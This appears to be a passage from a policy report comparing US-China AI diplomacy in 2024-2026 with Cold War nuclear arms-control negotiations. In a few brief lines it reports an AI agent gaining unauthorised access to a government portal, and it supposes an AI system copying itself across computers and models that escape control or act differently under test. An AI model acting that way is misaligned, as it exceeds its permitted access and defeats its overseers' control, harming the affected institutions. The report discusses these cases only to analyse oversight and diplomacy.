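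Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also set a goal in Seoul that was specific enough to check. They aimed to develop proposals on when a frontier model's risks would become severe, in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. Companies did better on a similar task with the same deadline. Twelve of the twenty that signed in Seoul eventually published frameworks. One likely reason is that a company can write its framework alone, while the governments had to agree with one another. The Trump administration had also taken office three weeks before Paris, with different priorities from Biden's.

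About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. In his summit speech, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month and continued testing models. A government's refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that it is doing less about frontier risk.

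A signature can be equally weak evidence of a government's position. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China joined more than 80 countries in a declaration on wider access to AI and trustworthy systems. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The United States could do both because the declaration created no rules and appointed no one to supervise them. Companies at the summit also promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These steps may be useful, but they would not restrain a dangerous model.

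### Declarations on military AI

Governments have negotiated a separate series of declarations on military AI. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. The United States then promoted a more detailed declaration, which more than 50 countries have endorsed, though China and Russia have not. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint" that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, among other things. The United States supported it, but China did not. At a third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the resulting text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

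The great powers stopped signing as the texts became more detailed, which one would expect from Downs and colleagues' argument about easy promises. But American politics changed over the same period, and the Trump administration had already refused to sign at Paris even though the text there was vague. Three conferences are too few to separate the two explanations.

It is also hard to find anything the signatories did differently. Since 2012 the US Defense Department has required designers of autonomous weapons to let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, so for the United States the American declaration mostly restated existing policy. Allies without such a policy may have had more to change, but armed forces publish little about how their weapons make decisions.

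### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Their officials met for one day in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

Presidents Biden and Xi reached a more definite agreement in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It changed little for the United States, since the Pentagon had made a similar commitment in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. China had not previously matched that commitment, despite American requests, and had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint two months earlier. Its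 public position was therefore new, though it may never have planned to let a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement is also narrower than the American policy, which requires human involvement in actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as in carrying it out. If an AI system mistook radar signals for incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would have made the decision and nobody would have broken the Lima statement, even though the AI's error had caused the war. Neither government has explained how it would show the other that it was keeping even the narrower promise.

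### The dialogue and the incident channel

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) said the meeting helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists in US-China technology relations, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

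Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in Manhattan. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a means of communication and did not seek a treaty. China's first account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the proposal. Less than a week after the meeting, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they had agreed to an incident channel.

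They also announced an AI dialogue, which by China's count had already met once. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held the first session during their latest trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was a change from Geneva, where diplomats and national security officials had led the delegations. Trade negotiators meet often, and the September talks were their eighth round, so the dialogue has a regular venue. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt it, and the lead negotiators are not specialists in how AI models fail.

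In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of what the United States wants from the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he hoped it would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That would be more substantial than a general exchange of views, but each country could still release any model it liked.

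### Comparing the two sides' accounts

The American and Chinese texts from September are almost identical on the dialogue and the channel. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version said "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also said, as Berkowitz reported, that both sides had agreed to the name "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". That mismatch is a reason to be cautious when only one government reports an agreement.

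| Subject | American source | Chinese source | What neither side has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | White House account of the meeting | Chinese account, with the same point | How either side would show that it was complying |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | State Council text | Participants, detailed agenda, dates after November |
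| Incident channel, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | State Council text | Which incidents count, who answers, what follows a warning |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, as an expectation | Not in the September text | Which methods, and who would share them |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's television interview | Only a general call for human control of AI | Any text of the promise |

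The military promise that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting is the least well documented of the five. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it, but this is only weak evidence that Xi made no such promise, because the account also left out the AI dialogue and the incident channel, which China had confirmed in writing eight weeks before. The omission counts for something because Xinhua did report a joint decision, to draw up an action plan for stable relations, and one might expect it to report a promise about war as well. Xi's call to keep AI under human control is equally weak evidence that he made the promise. The title of Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, shows that the same idea was in circulation before the Washington summit ended.

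Bessent also gave two versions of the promise in one interview. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. If AI controlled such a gun, firing it without a human's approval would break the first version but not the second. Anyone putting the promise in writing would have to choose between the two versions and decide whether approving a plan in advance counts as being involved.

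China and the US may soon have a suitable document for recording this. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details, and neither government has said that the memorandum will mention AI.

### Have the talks and the channel been used?

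By early December, neither government appeared to have announced holding the November session of the dialogue. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. They may have counted that conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately. If neither happened, both governments missed a deadline they had set two months earlier. The lack of an announcement is a bad sign for a dialogue meant to build trust, although public sessions can also fail to produce results, as the one in Geneva did.

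There is no public evidence that either side has used the incident channel or that it is operational. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Treasury and trade officials negotiated it, but an urgent warning about an AI system would require people with the expertise to assess it and others with the authority to respond. The 1963 Cold War hotline, by contrast, had a known location at each end. Governments have also not published an AI equivalent of the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which set out what a country must report.

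Even a well-staffed channel would depend on companies to report incidents. According to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. Information Age reported that nobody told the Australian government until September. A government cannot warn a rival about an incident it has not heard of, so the channel needs domestic rules that make companies report quickly.

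The channel also works only if governments want to send the warning. If an AI system were copying itself across computers in both countries, the government that discovered it first would probably want the other's help. But a government would have good reason to keep quiet if the incident exposed its secret hacking programme or a weakness in its defences. The channel could therefore fail in the second case without either side acting in bad faith. An agreed list of reportable incidents would make that silence a clear breach, provided the other side eventually found out.

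### Chips, global rules and mutual suspicion

Neither country has slowed its AI development for the sake of these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, AsiaOne reports. The new measures cover chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the fragile improvement in relations.

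The restrictions do not break any promise, because the United States never agreed to discuss them. Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks, although Stanciuc describes them as the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. China accepted the dialogue anyway, perhaps because it values talks about AI risk for their own sake, because it had nothing to lose by talking, or because it was willing to talk in return for the tariff cuts and longer trade truce the two sides were negotiating at the same time.

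In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xi sounded more open to an agreement, but his call for human control does not commit China to any particular limit. China also has a reason to favour international restraint while American chip controls hold it back. Trump objected to global rules, which leaves room for a bilateral deal, but in September he was also reluctant to add new guardrails at home in case the United States lost its lead.

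China may now be close enough to make that lead feel insecure. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3% below their American rivals on benchmarks, compared with 15% early in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But benchmarks can understate practical differences between models, and Bessent thinks Chinese chips are many years behind. A narrow gap could push the United States to negotiate, because it makes a safe victory in the race less likely, but it also makes each new chip restriction look more urgent.

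Each government has also treated warnings about AI as a trick that helps the other. Before the September summit, Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. ChinaTechNews reports that both then softened their language. But in November Bessent still argued that American companies had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He was describing a threat from China, and the natural response to that is to race. A shared threat would have to frighten both governments regardless of who built the model.

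### First steps or cheap talk

People who see these agreements as first steps do not expect them to limit AI yet. ABC News quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, as saying that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". At a Brookings Institution event in October, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested that the two sides begin with "selective sharing" by discussing a few incidents, including ones already in the news, before negotiating rules about what each must disclose. Chan also thought Beijing's official approval of the talks mattered because it allowed Chinese officials to take part.

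At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said he hoped for something between cooperation and unrestrained competition. Experts could compare ways to test whether a model might escape human control, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Neither country would have to hold back for these exchanges to happen. They might also give the two governments a common way to measure danger, which they would need before they could agree on a threshold. The 1979 convention on air pollution began with similarly general cooperation, and its members later agreed on firm limits.

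James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was more doubtful. Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage, he replied, "The short answer is no." He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations. He preferred to begin with standards, principles and guidelines. In terms of the two-state game, he doubted that both sides considered disaster likely enough to accept limits, and a hotline alone would not change that.

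So far the evidence fits the sceptical reading slightly better, because neither government has given up anything it wanted and the channel has no known staff. A government that meant to race would have signed everything Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026. But the dialogue is only a few months old, and a government that wanted a serious agreement would probably begin much the same way.

The two readings predict different behaviour. If the governments are serious, they should be willing to name the officials who answer the channel, publish what counts as a serious incident, and report an incident that embarrasses them. They could do the first two within weeks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a hug and warm words alongside unresolved disputes over chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit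 in Miami.

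## How nuclear rivals reached binding agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, but from 1963 they signed a series of binding agreements on nuclear weapons. Declassified records of the talks show what each government knew about the danger, when it knew, and what else had to change before it would sign.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on controlling atomic weapons failed, although both governments said they recognised the danger. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, both supported the UN General Assembly's first resolution, which set up a commission on eliminating atomic weapons. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. The authority would carry out inspections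 in all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. The Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some, whereas Baruch's plan would have made the Soviets open their territory and stop their bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

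More evidence of the bomb's power would probably not have helped the rivals reach agreement. Stalin responded to Hiroshima by speeding up his own programme, because he feared a bomb in American hands. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes an American government that disliked depending on nuclear weapons and kept looking for ways to control them, but feared that the Soviets would get ahead if it stopped developing them.

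### Fallout

Fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear explosions, was closer to a shared threat because it could land on anyone, including the country that set off the bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected it to explode with the force of 8 million tons of TNT, but the force was about 15 million, according to the State Department history *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Fallout sickened people on a nearby atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one crew member died. A military analysis from that May, cited by Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, found that such a bomb contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test also fell on Japan.

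The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, but its own studies raised questions about strontium-90. The body treats this radioactive substance like calcium, so children who drink contaminated milk store it in their bones and teeth. In 1958 a UN scientific committee with American and Soviet members reported that even very small doses of radiation could cause genetic harm.

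The same year, scientists and other residents of St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure how much strontium-90 children had absorbed. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, an analysis of 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960, showed that the method worked. In 1963 the survey announced that children's uptake had risen thirty-fold since 1951, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The survey's laboratory did not start work until 1961, so its measurements cannot have contributed to President Eisenhower's decision to suspend testing, which he announced in August 1958, although the encyclopedia says the survey probably did.

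Measurements of strontium-90 in children's teeth may have helped the 1963 treaty through the Senate, where a St. Louis doctor presented the results. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. The Senate did not have this more striking figure, because the children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until the end of the decade.

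Nobody then had a reliable estimate of how many people fallout would kill. In 2001 a US government study tentatively put the number at more than 11,000. Leaders acted without such a figure partly because they feared political damage. Eisenhower complained in May 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation". Soviet leaders faced less pressure at home, but they heard warnings too. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, published an estimate of the long-term deaths from fallout in 1958. He later urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to resume testing, but Khrushchev overruled him.

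### A pledge to stop testing

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests, which put the United States under pressure to do the same. Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to study this. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide when a suspicious tremor needed an inspection.

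The experts finished their report on 21 August. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too, and the three countries began negotiating a permanent ban on 31 October. This is good evidence that a joint technical finding can change policy, though Eisenhower had other reasons to stop. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had told the government that it expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of 1958, so stopping tests would protect that lead.

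The testing moratorium was a non-binding commitment with no inspectors and no set penalty. Apart from two Soviet tests in its first days, the three countries appear to have kept it for almost three years, although the United States suspected the Soviet Union of testing in secret. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. By 5 September it had carried out three tests, and President Kennedy ordered American underground testing to resume. The United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962.

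Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin explained that the United States had been ahead and that his country could not let it keep that advantage, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The American lead that made a freeze attractive to Washington was therefore a reason for Moscow to break it. The same problem appears in Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race, in which the leader may pause while the state behind keeps racing.

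The moratorium stopped nearly all testing by the three countries while it lasted, but it may have delayed tests more than it prevented them. They had carried out 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, or about 39 a year. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, which averages at least 50 a year over the four years from 1959 to 1962. The comparison is rough because the later figure includes underground tests and the Berlin crisis might have increased testing anyway. Even so, an assessment in the summer of 1961, before the two countries resumed testing, would have overstated the pledge's effect.

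### How many inspections?

A permanent ban on all tests required a way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In January 1959 the Americans announced that their latest underground tests had shown that this was much harder than the Geneva experts thought. The Soviets called the announcement a diversion, and they were right to doubt the figures. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

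Edward Teller, who directed one of the American weapons laboratories, added that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion. If muffling cut the signal to a tenth, a 50-kiloton blast would look like a 5-kiloton one. Technical evidence had helped the two governments when their scientists worked on it together, but now one side was producing it in secret and the other had no reason to believe it.

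In the spring of 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a deal that would have banned all nuclear tests except small underground ones, and put a moratorium on those. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and hopes of settling the remaining points at a summit that month disappeared.

The number of inspections remained in dispute. In his December 1962 *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) reminded Khrushchev that the United States had already come down from between 12 and 20 a year. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the next American figure was seven. An April 1963 newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), described a new Western plan that averaged slightly more than four, although the State Department denied discussing a specific number with Khrushchev.

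| Date | American position (inspections a year) | Soviet position (inspections a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | Officials discuss 100 among themselves | "No large number" |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none by the end of the year |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7; Kennedy willing to consider 6 or 5 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | Slightly more than 4, according to press reports | Khrushchev hints at withdrawing the offer |
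| July 1963 | Still seeking a ban with inspections if possible | None |

The American figure of 20 inspections a year came from aiming to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If five of those 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, their chance of visiting at least one test site would be 68% with 20 inspections, 31% with seven and 14% with three. Real inspectors would do better because they could choose the most suspicious tremors. Better seismology would also help by leaving fewer tremors unidentified.

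Seven inspections would therefore have been a noticeably stronger deterrent than three, but the number was probably not the main obstacle. The two sides never agreed on how inspections would work, and Khrushchev considered more than three a year equivalent to spying. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear of spying had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, in which the access needed to catch a cheat also reveals other secrets.

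Misunderstanding made the dispute worse. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter. Three months earlier, Soviet and American scientists had endorsed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", at a Pugwash conference, a private meeting of scientists from rival countries. Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations. Kennedy replied that the American scientists had spoken only for themselves, that none was a seismologist, and that the proposed sites were outside the most earthquake-prone areas. Unlike the Geneva experts, these scientists had no mandate from their governments, so Kennedy could easily set their conclusion aside.

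### From the Cuban crisis to the treaty

In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. In letters at the end of the crisis, Khrushchev proposed to keep discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy wrote that "perhaps now, as we step back from danger", they could make real progress.

The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban Missile Crisis was the hotline. Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive while their forces were on alert, so in June 1963 the governments agreed to install a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. Both had just experienced the danger of slow communication, and neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

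The test ban took longer. The United States proposed partial bans, which left out underground tests, in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected them until the late spring of 1963. In May, 34 American senators called for a partial ban, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. In June, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev called the best by any president since Roosevelt. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev accepted a partial ban on 2 July, explaining that it would avoid the problem of inspections. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text ten days later. The countries' foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

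The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, partly by sampling the air for the fallout that made these tests harmful, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

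### Why they signed

Concern about fallout best explains which tests the treaty banned. It doesn't explain when the treaty was agreed, because leaders had known about fallout for years and had still resumed atmospheric testing in 1961 and 1962. According to the State Department's summary of a record of the meeting where Kennedy approved the American tests, he was the only person there who appeared to worry about contaminated milk. Evidence of fallout probably mattered most because it made testing unpopular with voters, allies and neutral countries. In terms of the two-state game, it increased the damage that testing did to a country's reputation more than it raised leaders' estimates of disaster.

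The Cuban crisis fits the timing better, but only loosely, because the two sides stayed deadlocked over inspections for months afterwards and Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban. Fear of war may have made both leaders want an agreement without making them more willing to accept the available terms.

Both governments also hoped to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, and his administration worried most about China. The Soviets worried about West Germany. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told the Soviet ambassador that the two countries "would both be better off" if none of these states developed nuclear weapons. But when the American envoy Averell Harriman raised China in Moscow, Khrushchev replied that having the bomb would make the Chinese "more restrained". Harriman suspected that Khrushchev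 wanted the treaty partly to isolate China diplomatically. The two governments may therefore have supported the treaty for different reasons. The treaty did not stop China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The treaty also required little sacrifice from either side. Both had just completed large series of tests and could continue underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, could have doomed the treaty by opposing it in the Senate. They accepted it on conditions that included further testing, and the Pentagon was preparing larger underground tests by August 1963. The Nuclear Museum quotes the State Department's judgement that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". Downs and colleagues would expect rivals to sign this kind of shallow agreement. But the small sacrifice cannot fully explain why they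 signed, because the Soviets had turned down similar terms three times.

The two sides probably would not have signed the treaty unless it required little sacrifice and violations were easy to detect, since the proposed ban on underground tests met neither condition and failed. Public alarm about fallout gave leaders a reason to want this agreement, and the crisis and the quarrel with China may have influenced when they signed it. But these pressures built up together, so we cannot tell from one negotiation which of them were necessary.

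The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty hardly slowed the arms race, but it protected people from fallout. The scientist who supervised the St. Louis laboratory estimated that if testing had continued at the 1962 rate until the end of 1965, one-year-olds in the city would have absorbed a hundred times as much strontium-90. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, while France and China refused to sign and carried out more than 70 atmospheric tests between them by 1980. This suggests that the signatories might also have continued without a treaty, although the comparison is imperfect because France and China had newer weapons programmes.

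Compliance was good but not perfect. Some underground explosions leaked debris into the air, and American officials suspected "technical violations" by the Soviets. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which the two governments avoided criticising each other in public. They could presumably overlook a leak because it gave the other side no military advantage.

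### Satellites and the 1972 agreements

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two missile-defense sites, with 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

By then each side could photograph the other's missile silos and defence sites from space. The two countries agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists these among the agreements that the two countries verified with satellites, and presumably spies, but no inspectors. Satellites solved the problem that had defeated the comprehensive test ban, because each side could use them to count large objects without letting foreigners into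 its military bases.

Satellites also limited what the agreements could cover, because they could count silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile. The Americans tied a ban on such missiles to on-site inspection, which the Soviets refused, but the Americans also had little wish to give up their lead in the technology. The interim agreement therefore limited launchers but not warheads, and the number of warheads rose.

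Emanuel Adler's 1992 article *The Emergence of Cooperation* traces both governments' interest in limiting missile defences, which seem harmless, to a group of American scientists and strategists who developed a theory of arms control in the late 1950s and early 1960s. They argued that each side is safer when both know that neither could survive a nuclear war. A country with good missile defences might think it could strike first and block the weakened retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to overcome them. Members of the group took these ideas into the Kennedy administration and discussed them with Soviet scientists at meetings such as Pugwash.

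When American leaders made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he rejected it, saying that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed a treaty based on the American theory. Adler's explanation fits this change. It suggests that experts can help rivals by giving them a shared idea of what makes a situation dangerous, as well as by supplying facts. The experts in Geneva in 1958 had agreed on how to detect a test, but their governments still disagreed about the purpose of a ban.

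The Soviets also had a simpler reason to change their minds. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved a missile defence system that the Soviets might have struggled to match. A government that expected to lose a race in defences would want to limit them whether or not it accepted the theory. Soviet leaders could have signed for either reason or both. The scientists' meetings left more records than the leaders' private thinking did.

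### Inspectors at the missile plants

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union went much further and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction, and could visit bases at short notice. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check what left it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States created a new agency in 1988 to carry out the inspections and escort Soviet inspectors at American sites.

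A total ban made checking easier because finding a single missile proved a violation. Under a limit of 500, an inspector who found one would have to know how many others there were to tell whether it was illegal.

The greatest change was that Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to let inspectors into the Soviet Union. He wanted to open up Soviet society and reduce the cost of the arms race, so secrecy mattered less to him than it had to Khrushchev. His reforms fit Vaynman's argument that domestic upheaval can make a rival seem less hostile. Once the Soviets accepted intrusive inspections, American officials also worried about revealing secrets to inspectors at sensitive sites in the United States, and they scaled back their own demands.

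Scientific evidence of danger may have contributed to the INF Treaty, but Soviet politics and the wish to remove American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes explain it better. In 1983 American scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could cool the planet after a nuclear war. Soviet researchers reached similar results, and Gorbachev later said that this work had influenced him. But the treaty removed only a few per cent of the two countries' nuclear weapons, so it did little about that danger.

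The inspections also made later ones easier to accept. Baker notes that the two countries inspected intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones, and that all the strongest systems for checking compliance with nuclear agreements grew out of weaker ones. The START I treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons.

### How long the treaties lasted

Most of these agreements have now ended:

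| Agreement | Main means of checking | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Sensors outside the other country's territory | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Interim agreement on missile launchers, 1972 | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspections until 2001, then satellites and other intelligence | Ended in 2019 |
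| START I, 1991 | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections | Expired in February 2026 |

Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on a comprehensive test ban. Countries agreed on the text of one in 1996, but the treaty is not in the table because it has never entered into force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

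The United States found that Russia had developed a missile forbidden by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and after years of argument the United States withdrew. Verification had not failed, but a government that detects cheating must still find a response that brings its rival back into compliance. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. Neither legal duties nor inspectors kept these treaties in force once one party thought it would do better outside them.

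There are too few of these cases to calculate how often a shared danger leads rivals to make binding agreements, and historians study them partly because they produced famous treaties. The cases are also not independent, since the same two governments learned from one negotiation to the next. Some outcomes are hard to classify. The talks of 1958 to 1963 could count as a success or a failure, because they produced a ban on some nuclear tests but not all. The cases are more useful for showing what obstructed agreement, because negotiators on both sides left records of their objections.

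### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Its inspections stopped well before its limits ended. Both countries paused inspections during the Covid pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but both governments said they would respect the limits. Without inspections, it was harder for the United States to verify that Russia was doing so. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

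In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he did not formally reply. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limit on Russian or U.S. deployed strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump called for a new and better treaty and wanted it to include China.

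Non-binding restraint may have replaced New START for a time. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia discussed a successor. Russia said publicly that it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Wolf (2026). Both countries had set a precedent by observing the 1972 interim agreement for years after it expired. But that agreement limited launchers, which satellites could count, while New START also limited warheads, which are much harder to count from space.

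The promised discussions do not seem to have taken place. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not holding talks on the subject. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

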